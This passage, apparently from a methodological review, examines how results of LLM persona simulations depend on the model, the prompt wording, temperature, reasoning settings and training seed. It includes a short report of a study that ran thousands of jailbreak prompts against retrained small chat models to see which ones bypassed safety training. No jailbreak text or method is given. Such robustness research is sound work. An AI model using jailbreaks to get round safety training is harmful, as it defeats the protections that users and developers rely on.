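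The interaction between role and model deserves as much attention as their main effects. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. The model explained only 7.4% of the variance in how useful the responses were, but the interaction between model and prompt explained 24%. The best model on average would therefore have been a poor guide to the best model for a given prompt. *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (2026) found that the effect of the persona also depended on the model when three models chose colours in character. The persona explained 23% of the variance in hue within GPT-4.1-mini, 5% within GPT-4o-mini and 3% within GPT-5-mini, so a pooled figure would not describe any of the three well.

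### Recognising the model in the text

Another way to compare the two influences is to test how well a classifier can identify each from the text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* did this with the 145,090 posts and comments already described. The researchers rotated five models among the personas, so that no persona was tied to a single model. The same kind of classifier that had identified the right persona 32.6% of the time identified the right model 92% of the time, against about 20% by chance. On personas that were not in its training data, it still identified the right model 90% of the time.

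The models evidently keep recognisable habits of writing in every role. GLM-4's characters say that things "resonate deeply", and Gemma 4's tell people to "stop trying". The 92% accuracy for models and the 32.6% accuracy for personas are not shares of a common total. Picking one of 43 personas is harder than picking one of five models, and the persona result is better relative to chance (14 times chance, against less than five).

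The researchers also averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, it was the same model with a different persona. Even this comparison is somewhat biased towards same-model matches, because for each combination, up to 42 others share its model and only four share its persona.

Whether the role or the model appears to have the larger effect can depend on the method. When the researchers pooled each simulated user's posts and represented them by meaning instead of by word frequencies, one classifier recovered the persona 83% of the time and the model 79% of the time. With a representation built to capture style, it recovered the persona 22% of the time and the model 76% of the time. The role shows mainly in the content of the posts and the model mainly in their style.

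In the same study's two-model simulations, the user's model explained 10.2% of the variance in how many comments a user's posts attracted, and the persona explained 8.6%. In the four-model simulations, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's influence grows as the mix becomes more diverse, and the most popular model, gpt-oss-20b, did increase its lead. But the choice of models also affects the model's share. Every four-model simulation in that analysis included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular of the four, while many two-model simulations lacked one or both. Among the two-model simulations, leaving out those with GLM-4 lowers the model's share from 10.2% to 2.3%, and leaving out those with Magistral raises it to 25.2%.

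### When the wording outweighs the role

Three phrasings are too few to show which part of a prompt causes the trouble. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) separately varied the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1 to 5, I to V or A to E). Each part had five versions meant to be equivalent, which gave $5^4 = 625$ wordings for each of five personas, or 3,125 prompts per item. They ran these prompts on 13 small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

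For each prompt, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the five answers directly, so they didn't have to average over randomly sampled answers. They compared two sets of probabilities by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, needed to turn one set into the other. Moving all the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a distance of 1. On a standard personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, the answer probabilities from two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05, depending on the model.

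Schwager and colleagues then used squared distances in place of squared deviations to find the share of the variation, $R^2$, that each component explains. Their main result is the *artifact share*:

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{sum of } R^2 \text{ for the four wording components}}{\text{that sum} + R^2 \text{ for the persona}}$$

If the persona explained 20% of the variation and the four wording components explained 15%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the artifact share would be 35/55, or 64%. The persona would still be the largest single influence, so a share above 50% means only that the four components together explain more of the variation than the persona does.

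The artifact share was above 50% for most models and most items. The persona counted for more in the larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the share stayed above 50% for some items. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. This helps the study's case, because one might dispute whether two descriptions of a person are equivalent, but "A" and "1" are plainly equivalent labels for the same answer.

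The contrast with the 0.5% in *Stable Personas* again comes partly from the roles. The personas in *The Unsampled Truth* are everyday sketches, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga, and the items concern whether that person is talkative. The description is barely relevant to the question, so the rest of the prompt can influence the answer more. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also note that the result depends on the variants they chose. The models differ as well, since most of those in *Stable Personas* are far larger.

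The analysis covers only main effects and leaves much of the variation unexplained. Because the data contain no random draws, the rest must come from interactions, such as an instruction that changes one persona's answers more than another's. Averaging over many wordings would reduce this problem for a given persona, while using a single fixed wording would hide it.

### What the role leaves undetermined

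The residual, the part of the variation that the known factors don't explain, also needs careful interpretation. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 characters from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 of the participant's attributes, including age, country and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each character. Separate regressions predicted the real people's answers and each model's answers from the attributes.

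To put the three on one scale, Suchecki and Florès divide every variance by the variance of the human answers to the same question. If $V$ is a model's total variance on that scale and $R^2$ the proportion that the attributes predict, then

$$\text{explained} = R^2 \times V, \qquad \text{residual} = (1 - R^2) \times V$$

| Source of the answers | $R^2$ | Total variance | Explained | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
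| People | 0.192 | 1 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.695 | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 |

(These are averages over the 15 questions, so multiplying the columns gives only approximately the same results.)

Simulated people who share the same 31 attributes seldom disagree, although real people who share them often do. The human figures are used here as a baseline for how much the role determines. Against that baseline, which of the two models ranks higher depends on the measure. The attributes predict a larger proportion of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but they produce more variation in Gemini's, because GPT-5-mini's answers vary less overall. A study that reported only $R^2$ would suggest that personas affect GPT-5-mini more.

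The residual includes both randomness and anything the regression failed to capture, such as a combination of attributes that has a larger effect than the attributes have separately. When Suchecki and Florès ran GPT-5-mini three times on 1,000 of the characters, the variation between runs was 12% of the human residual, or about 0.10. That is roughly two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's own residual of 0.147. Gemini ran at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical, so most of its larger residual presumably reflects how it combines the attributes.

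Two models can disagree even when $R^2$ is high within each. The characters' average answer on whether most people can be trusted was 0.56 human standard deviations below the real participants' average on Gemini and 0.49 above it on GPT-5-mini. The same 14,000 characters therefore differed in trust by more than one standard deviation between the two models.

### Conditions without a role

Many designs add a baseline condition, with a blank prompt or the task alone, to measure how each model answers without an assigned role. If a model scores 18 with the moderate character, researchers need this baseline to tell whether the role raised the score from 8 or left it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used the model without the persona as the baseline in their replayed stories.

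A baseline can also reveal differences between models that strong roles hide. Without a role, the average ADHD score in *Stable Personas* ranged from 7.9 on DeepSeek to 17.9 on Claude, and the choice of model explained about 53% of the variance. With the low character, all seven averages were between 0 and 2.3. Haase and colleagues saw the same pattern in their eating-disorder study. Without a persona, scores covered nearly the whole scale, mainly because the models differed. A prompt describing a healthy person brought the scores of the four models tested close to zero.

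The blank condition does not remove every role from the model, because the default assistant still answers. Subtracting the assistant's score from the trader's therefore compares two characters on one model. The assistant's score also does not show what the model will add to other roles. Of the seven models, Claude had the highest ADHD score without an assigned role and the lowest with the moderate character. Across the seven, the correlation between those two scores is 0.02. This figure is rough because there are so few models, but it gives no support to the idea that a model carries its baseline into its roles.

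The size of the role's effect also depends on how the baseline is measured. Models without a role averaged 14.7 on the questionnaire, not far below the moderate character, but raters who read their workday stories gave them 2.2, close to the low character. The low role therefore changed the models' behaviour a great deal as measured by the questionnaire, but hardly at all as measured by the raters. Perhaps the questionnaire prompts a model with no role to claim some symptoms, but this can't be confirmed from the blank condition.

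Deleting a role prompt removes the trait, the instruction to be a person, and a paragraph of text, so any of these could explain a difference between results with and without the prompt. To isolate the trait, a researcher can add a control prompt that describes a person at the same length and in the same style but leaves out the trait.

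## Extending a result to other settings of the same model

A crossed design can separate the effect of the trader from the effect of the model that plays him, but it is often run at only one temperature and one reasoning effort. Other people will run the same model at other settings. For the simplest choices, we can calculate the result at one temperature from the result at another. For most other settings, we have to run the model again to find the result.

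### What temperature does to a choice

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, which researchers call a logit. The sampling program divides every logit by the temperature $T$ and then turns the results into probabilities:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If a character has only two options, the probability of choosing one is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is that option's logit minus the other's.

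The next table shows how often each of two hypothetical characters shares. The first character's logit for "share" is 1 higher than its logit for "keep", and the second character's is 1 lower.

| Temperature | Character who leans towards sharing | Character who leans towards keeping | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 46 points |
| 0.6 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 68 points |
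| 0.1 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% | 50% | almost 100 points |

At temperature 1 the generous character keeps the money in more than a quarter of its games, but at 0.1 it almost never does. A study that compared only the averages would find that temperature had no effect, however many games it ran.

A regression can miss the effect in the same way. The log-odds of sharing are $g/T$, so changing the temperature scales them. A single additive temperature term estimates a shift in the same direction for every character, but lowering the temperature makes generous characters more likely to share and stingy ones less likely. Phelps and Russell's non-significant temperature effect therefore does not rule out an effect of this kind.

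When the choice is a single token, a researcher who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the result at other temperatures without further runs. Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ raises the odds of one option over another to the power $1/T$, so the option that is more likely at one temperature is also more likely at every other.

Neither rule holds once the character writes something before choosing. Suppose a character can open its answer in three ways. At temperature 1, one opening has probability 0.4 and always leads to keeping the money, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to sharing. The character then shares 60% of the time at temperature 1, 55% at 0.6 and only 10% at 0.1, because a low temperature favours the single likeliest opening. A researcher who tested only 0.6 and 1 would conclude that this character usually shares, which is false at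 0.1. Models that reason may write hundreds of tokens before answering, so nobody can do this calculation for them in practice.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate the participants in 29 sets of tests, where 2,073 people had picked their favourite visual designs. They predicted that temperature and top-p would not affect how closely the simulated preferences matched the real ones. They lowered each setting in turn from 1 to 0.2 and found no significant difference, which they took as support for their prediction.

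However, each comparison rests on only 78 tasks. When Kuric and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2, agreement between simulated and real participants on the favourite design rose from 53% to 65% of tasks, and that change was not significant either. A comparison of this size could therefore fail to detect a 12-point difference between temperatures.

The opposite problem is just as common with simulated participants, because researchers can easily add runs until a small difference becomes significant. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports no significance tests on its scores for this reason. At a temperature of 0.3, repeated runs varied so little that more simulations could have made the differences significant. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) also considers the size of the differences, comparing a Mistral model's answers at five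 temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The number of significant differences rose slightly as the temperatures got further apart, but most of these differences were very small.

Researchers can use *equivalence testing* to conclude that the difference between two settings is small. They first set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. They then run two one-sided tests, which check whether the true difference is below the upper margin and above the lower margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, researchers can treat the settings as equivalent for that claim. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins.

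Suppose that a character cooperates in 62% of runs at one temperature and 60% at another, and that the margin is 5 percentage points.

| Runs at each temperature | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.3 to 13.3 points | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.5 to 4.5 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 points | Yes | Yes |

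With 100 runs, the study is simply inconclusive. With 10,000, the temperatures differ, but by too little to matter.

The right margin depends on the claim. A margin of five points is small compared with the 33 points between Phelps and Russell's altruistic and competitive groups, but it is most of the 7 points between their selfish and competitive groups. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because any two settings would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

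An equivalence test on the group average still can't detect the changes in the two opposite characters, because their average stays the same. The researcher has to look at how much individual characters change. Testing each one separately, with 60 characters and 2,000 runs at each of two temperatures, would take 240,000 runs. Estimating the standard deviation of the change across characters would take fewer. If the average change is zero but the standard deviation is 20 points, about a third of the characters change by more than 20 points, assuming a normal distribution.

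### 252 ways to simulate one survey

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter for *silicon samples*, or sets of simulated survey respondents. Nine models simulated 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one comparing gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Four models ran at low and high reasoning effort, and the other five at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Cummins combined these 28 pairings of model and setting with three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting the questions, giving 252 configurations.

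Among the real people, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. Among the simulated ones, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, depending on the configuration. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with full demographic information and one question at a time. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Correlation between the questionnaires |
|---|---|
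| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

A correlation from 85 respondents has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the dip at 0.5 may be chance. The drop from 0.24 to −0.18 is harder to attribute to chance. The lack of a steady trend makes interpolation risky, since someone who had tested only 0 and 1 would have expected about 0.2 at 0.5. Other studies do find a trend. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the correlations from all three models moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above each model's default.

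Cummins's study measures agreement with human data rather than the characters' behaviour itself. If agreement changes between two configurations, the simulated answers must have changed, because the human data stayed the same. But different answers can agree equally well with the human data. Correlations of 0.11 and 0.41 are both 0.15 away from the human figure of 0.26, although they describe quite different populations. The full range from −0.26 to 0.71 also covers nine models, so it overstates how much a user of any one model could change the result by changing settings.

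Cummins then applied the same approach to a widely cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to a survey on the 2016 US election. For each respondent, the model predicted one answer from the others. Argyle and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of survey items was associated in the real answers and in the simulated ones. In Cummins's recalculation, the correlation between the two sets of associations was 0.72.

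Cummins repeated the procedure for 500 of the respondents, using four later models with various settings, prompt styles and amounts of information. Of the 66 configurations, 53 produced enough usable answers, and the others failed because the models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. Among the 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some of these correlations are based on as few as six respondents, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100. A researcher who chose a single defensible configuration could therefore have reported either poor or excellent agreement.

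Looking for one best configuration does not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full information did best on the election survey, but in the questionnaire study it ranked only at the 27th percentile for reproducing the correlation. Cummins also chose the best configuration on half of the 85 people and tested it on the rest. The simulated and human correlations were 0.169 and 0.165 in the first half, but −0.02 and 0.357 in the second. With the 500 election respondents, the chosen configuration performed much more consistently (0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second), perhaps because chance had less effect in the larger sample.

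Changing the settings seems less likely to alter the direction of a large effect than its size. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh simulated answers to three questions from a 2024 US election survey under 600 specifications, varying the model, persona, question framing, temperature and other choices. The difference between simulated supporters of the two parties was in the same direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which used temperatures of 0 and 0.6 and three prompts, the accuracy of the simulated answers varied, but giving the model a fuller description of the person improved it in every case.

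### Stable averages, unstable answers

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether settings change how well personas answer questions. Five small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters played 41 personas, such as a biologist, a Republican and an old person. Each persona answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 48 combinations of four persona formats, four task formats and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). Guerra-Solano and Li call all three "hyperparameters", although the persona and task formats are ways of wording the prompt.

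One of their measures is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between two of the 48 combinations. Another concerns the individual questions:

$$I_Q = 1 - \frac{\text{questions the persona got right in every combination}}{\text{questions it got right in at least one}}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy differed by only 1 percentage point between combinations, on average, but $I_Q$, averaged over the personas, was 58%. So of the questions that a persona could answer correctly, it also got more than half wrong at least once. As with the two characters who shared and kept, many individual results changed while the average stayed nearly constant.

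The 58% figure partly reflects chance. If a persona answers a question correctly 95% of the time regardless of the settings, it will answer correctly in all 48 combinations only 8.5% of the time ($0.95^{48}$). Two-thirds of the combinations used a temperature above 0, so $I_Q$ would have been well above zero even if the formats had made no difference. A fair baseline would be 48 runs of one combination.

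When Guerra-Solano and Li varied one factor at a time, changing the task format generally caused the most instability and changing the temperature the least. Two of the four task formats asked the persona to explain its reasoning before answering, which changes the task more than a rewording would.

The best and worst personas also depended on the combination of settings. For each model, Guerra-Solano and Li compared a stable combination (temperature 0, a bare persona name and an answer with no explanation) with an unstable one (temperature 1, an instruction to adopt the persona's identity and an explanation in character). All three factors changed at once, so we can't tell which one was responsible, but the comparison does show that "the biologist does best" may be true of only one configuration.

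### Settings other than temperature

Top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so a small change in $p$ can change behaviour abruptly. The character who shares 73% of the time at temperature 1 still does so with top-p at 0.75, because "share" alone does not reach 0.75 and the program keeps both options. With top-p at 0.7, "share" is enough by itself, and the character shares every time.

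Top-p also interacts with temperature. If the program applies temperature first, lowering it from 1 to 0.6 with top-p at 0.8 raises that character's rate of sharing from 73% to 100%, because "share" then has a probability of 84% and the program discards "keep". Without top-p, the rate would rise only to 84%. Kuric and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a fixed baseline, which can't reveal such interactions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* instead tried three sampling methods, with five thresholds each, at every temperature.

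No formula converts results at one level of reasoning effort into results at another, because the choice depends on the text before it, and more reasoning changes that text. A trader who reasons at length might decide to make a fairer offer, or might conclude that he has no obligation to.

The system prompt and the tools are also part of the configuration. A character with access to web search reads text that the experimenter didn't write and that may change by next month. Even if the character never uses a tool, descriptions of the tools typically take up part of its context. A result from characters without tools therefore may not extend to the same characters working as agents.

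A study can also use different settings at different stages. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* used a temperature of 1.0 to write the personas and 0.3 to answer as them. Reporting a single temperature for such a study would be misleading.

### What users of hosted models can still set

Most of these experiments varied temperature, but the leading laboratories have removed that setting from many of their newer hosted models and let users set the amount of reasoning instead.

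| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Users should leave them out, and some values cause an error | Always on, with five effort levels (high by default) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google ignores them | Users choose a thinking level (medium by default) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | Users choose an effort level, but can't turn reasoning off |

The details for Claude come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The model also rejects requests that force it to use a tool, so an experimenter can offer tools or forbid them, but can't require every character to use one.

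Google applies its rule to all Gemini releases after 3.6 Flash and plans to have future generations return an error when a request includes temperature. An error is better for researchers because it stops them from running the same configuration several times by mistake, as could happen with Claude Opus 4.7.

Researchers who want to study temperature can still run models with public weights themselves or use certain older hosted models. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". Those results apply only to the model with its reasoning turned off.

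Switching models can change the effort level if the researcher hasn't set it, because default values differ. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so a researcher who left effort unset would be comparing them at different settings. Telling a model in the prompt to reason less is no substitute for setting the effort. Anthropic found that an instruction to answer directly usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

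### Knowing which configuration produced the data

A model's name does not always identify its weights. OpenAI lists the undated name "gpt-4o" alongside dated versions such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The provider can point an undated name to newer weights while the researcher's code stays the same. Lin lists such silent updates among the common reasons a study cannot be replicated.

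A silent update can also look like an effect of a setting. If a researcher tests low reasoning effort in March and high effort in May, and the provider changes the weights in April, the comparison mixes the effect of effort with the difference between two models. Using a dated model name avoids most of this risk. Running the settings in random order also helps, because any update then affects them all about equally. The researcher can also repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the study and compare the answers.

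Sometimes a different model answers some of the requests. Safety classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and developers can choose to have declined requests sent to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. In a study of simulated characters, the declined requests would probably involve mostly the nastier characters. Opus might then play some of the villains while Fable played all the philanthropists, and a difference between models would look like a difference between roles. For research, it is safer to leave this option off and count the refusals.

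Lin recommends recording the provider, model, version, query date and settings, and keeping the exact prompts, raw outputs and code. For simulated characters on current models, a sufficient record would contain:

- the dated model name, the service used to reach the model, and the model that answered each request
- the date and time of each request
- every setting in the request, and the default value of every setting left out
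- the full system prompt, role prompt and tool descriptions
- all raw outputs, including refusals and invalid answers
- for models with public weights, the exact weight files, numerical precision, software and hardware

Hardware belongs on the list because Phi-3's results in Pohlmann and colleagues' study differed between two computers. The raw outputs matter because providers retire models. OpenAI, for example, announced that it would shut down "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" on 10 August 2026. After a shutdown, researchers can't rerun the configuration, but they can still reanalyse the stored answers.

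### Testing a range of settings

To make a claim about a range of settings, a researcher should first decide on the range. If the claim is that simulated traders give away less than simulated philanthropists on a certain model with public weights, a reasonable range might be temperatures from 0 to 1, top-p from 0.8 to 1 and three commonly used system prompts, all without tools. Cummins advises researchers to fix this list in advance, and ideally to register it publicly, so that they can't drop inconvenient settings later.

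A short trial run can show where the model stops giving usable answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures made the simulated answers more varied but produced many more invalid ones. Invalid answers can change the sample as refusals do, so the researcher should report their share at each setting.

The next step is to sample configurations from the range. Drawing 20 at random covers combinations that one-at-a-time changes would miss, such as a low temperature with a low top-p. Adding the extremes by hand also helps, because a random draw will almost never pick a temperature of exactly 0. Hosted models may have so few settings that sampling is unnecessary. With Claude Fable 5.2, for example, five effort levels and three system prompts make only 15 configurations, so a researcher can test them all.

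Every character should play in every configuration at least twice. With 30 traders, 30 philanthropists and 20 configurations, that takes 2,400 games. The analysis is the same as for roles and models, with configurations in place of models. Suppose the shift that all characters share from one configuration to another has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the interaction between character and configuration has a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over all characters is then nearly the same in every configuration, so the researcher can extend it to the whole range. But a typical character's result varies by about 15 points across configurations, so a claim that one trader is stingier than another may hold in only some of them.

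The researcher should also check the main claim in each configuration separately. Cummins recommends a *specification curve*, a graph that arranges the results from smallest to largest and marks the settings that produced each one. If the traders gave away less in all 20 randomly drawn configurations, the formula for behaviour that never occurs in a sample gives 95% confidence that the claim fails in less than 14% of the configurations in the range. This assumes that each configuration tested had enough games to show the direction reliably. Getting the limit below 5% would take 59 configurations.

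The published claim should then state the range of settings tested: "On this release, without tools, the traders gave away less than the philanthropists in all 20 configurations drawn at random from temperatures of 0 to 1, top-p values of 0.8 to 1 and three system prompts." A reader who wants to run the characters at temperature 1.5, or with web search, will have to test them again.

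## Extending a result from one model to a class of models

Running the traders and philanthropists on another model is a bigger change than adjusting a setting, because the other model has different weights. Researchers often ignore this and write "language models" when they tested only one or two. The phrase can refer to several classes of model, and a claim about each class needs different evidence.

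| Class | What the study must vary |
|---|---|
| Retrainings of one model | The random seed, through several complete training runs on the same data |
| Later releases under one name | The release, through several dated versions |
| One developer's family | The size and generation of that developer's models |
| Models of similar size | The developer, with size kept within a stated range |
| All current models | The developer, size and training method, in models drawn from a dated list |

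Evidence about one class of models does not necessarily apply to another. For example, ten models from ten developers also had ten different random seeds, but we can't tell from their results how much of the variation came from the seeds.

Later releases can't be tested because they don't exist yet. Developers change each release on purpose, so past releases are not a random sample of future ones. Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance shifted substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and the three GPT-3.5 releases in Phelps and Russell's study differed too. Testing past releases shows how much a result has changed so far, but a forecast also has to assume that future changes will be about as large.

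### The artifact and the procedure

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish a model *artifact* from the training *procedure* that made it. An artifact is one set of trained weights. A procedure includes the architecture, the training data, the method of setting the initial weights and the quantity that training minimises. One procedure can produce many artifacts, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. If the traders that GPT-3.5 simulates are stingy, that is a fact about one artifact. To find out whether OpenAI's procedure reliably produces models that simulate stingy traders, someone would have to repeat the training.

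Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different seeds. On each copy they built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and they tested these systems for gender bias with sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between a system's gender leaning for each occupation and real gender statistics. Accuracy hardly varied between the copies (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that variation came from training the pronoun systems, but the seed used to train BERT also contributed a lot, so a researcher with a single copy could have reported either a weak bias or a strong one.

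The score also depends on which occupations are in the test. Sellam and colleagues' *Multi-Bootstrap* deals with both sources of uncertainty together:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Calculate the average result for those seeds on those occupations.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how much the average varies.

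To compare two training methods, the researcher calculates the difference between them in every repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. If both versions of a model came from the same original training run, each repetition uses the same seeds for both, so that differences between seeds cancel out. In one such comparison, extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns reduced the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

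Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 models on the swapped sentences from the start. These models had an average bias of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models given extra training. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 with only the seeds resampled, 0.053 with only the occupations resampled, and 0.132 with both resampled. A researcher who resampled only the seeds, treating the 60 occupations as fixed, would have reported a clear improvement that might not hold for other occupations.

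In a study of simulated characters, the role prompts would replace the occupations. The method would then show how much the average might change with other training runs and characters.

### A hundred BERTs and fifty Pythias

Models from two training runs can look identical on a standard test and still behave very differently elsewhere. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration, though it is now of historical interest. It fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

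On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not. Accuracy on sentences of this type ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can do well on the standard test by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The standard data seldom expose this mistake, so how heavily each trained copy relies on the shortcut can depend on chance. Simulated characters could vary in a similar way. If nothing in a model's training determines how a simulated trader treats a partner, two training runs might produce models with equal benchmark scores whose traders treat partners differently.

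Results from *PolyPythias* are more reassuring. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models from Pythia, a set of open research models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They added nine new runs at each size, for a total of fifty including the originals. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and the models went through the same stages of learning at about the same points in training.

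Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two seeds give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

The researchers called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters, and both had sudden jumps in their training error. A researcher who had trained a single model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. Outliers are probably rarer among released models, because a developer who sees such jumps can restart the run.

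Whether a finding holds across training seeds depends on which property it describes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used Pythia seeds to study attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads appeared after roughly a thousand training steps in every seed, but their position in the network varied much more than their timing. A claim that such heads emerge early would therefore be more likely to hold for another seed than a claim about which layer contains them.

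### Repeated training in 2026

BERT and the small Pythias can't hold a conversation, so they provide little evidence about characters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by retraining small chat models. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 *data recipes* (ways of choosing and filtering the training text). They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different random seeds, which made 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round safety training) 20 times each.

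Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. After correcting for sampling noise, they correlated these rates between every pair of models.

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run (only the seed of the safety training differed) | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Pretraining a model again on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different data did. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same seed on their own hardware, the new models matched the original barely better than models with a different seed did.

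Whether a correlation of 0.81 is high enough depends on the claim. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run with the same recipe. But the best of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27% of such pairs of models. If roles behave like jailbreaks, a finding that hostile characters give more harmful answers could hold after retraining, but a finding that the pirate is the most harmful of them often would not.

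How often a model failed to refuse overall depended more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. These shares are rough, since the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Some results repeat across training runs better than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter models trained with three seeds. The ordinary models' average score varied by only half a point, but the effect of an extra stage of training on artificial data on a grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each setup for a similar technique, and some setups gained in one run and lost in another.

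In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers had been comparing training recipes on the assumption that a recipe would give the same score twice. When they varied only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark score. Variation in one setting is also a poor guide to variation in another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers repeated five ways of training political preferences into three models. The typical variation between seeds in their agreement score was 0.012 for the most stable combination of method and model and 0.076 for the least stable.

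Repeats like these are rarely available for frontier models, which cost too much to train many times for research. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers trained with different seeds, but those researchers did not release the intermediate versions. The 2026 experiments described here used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

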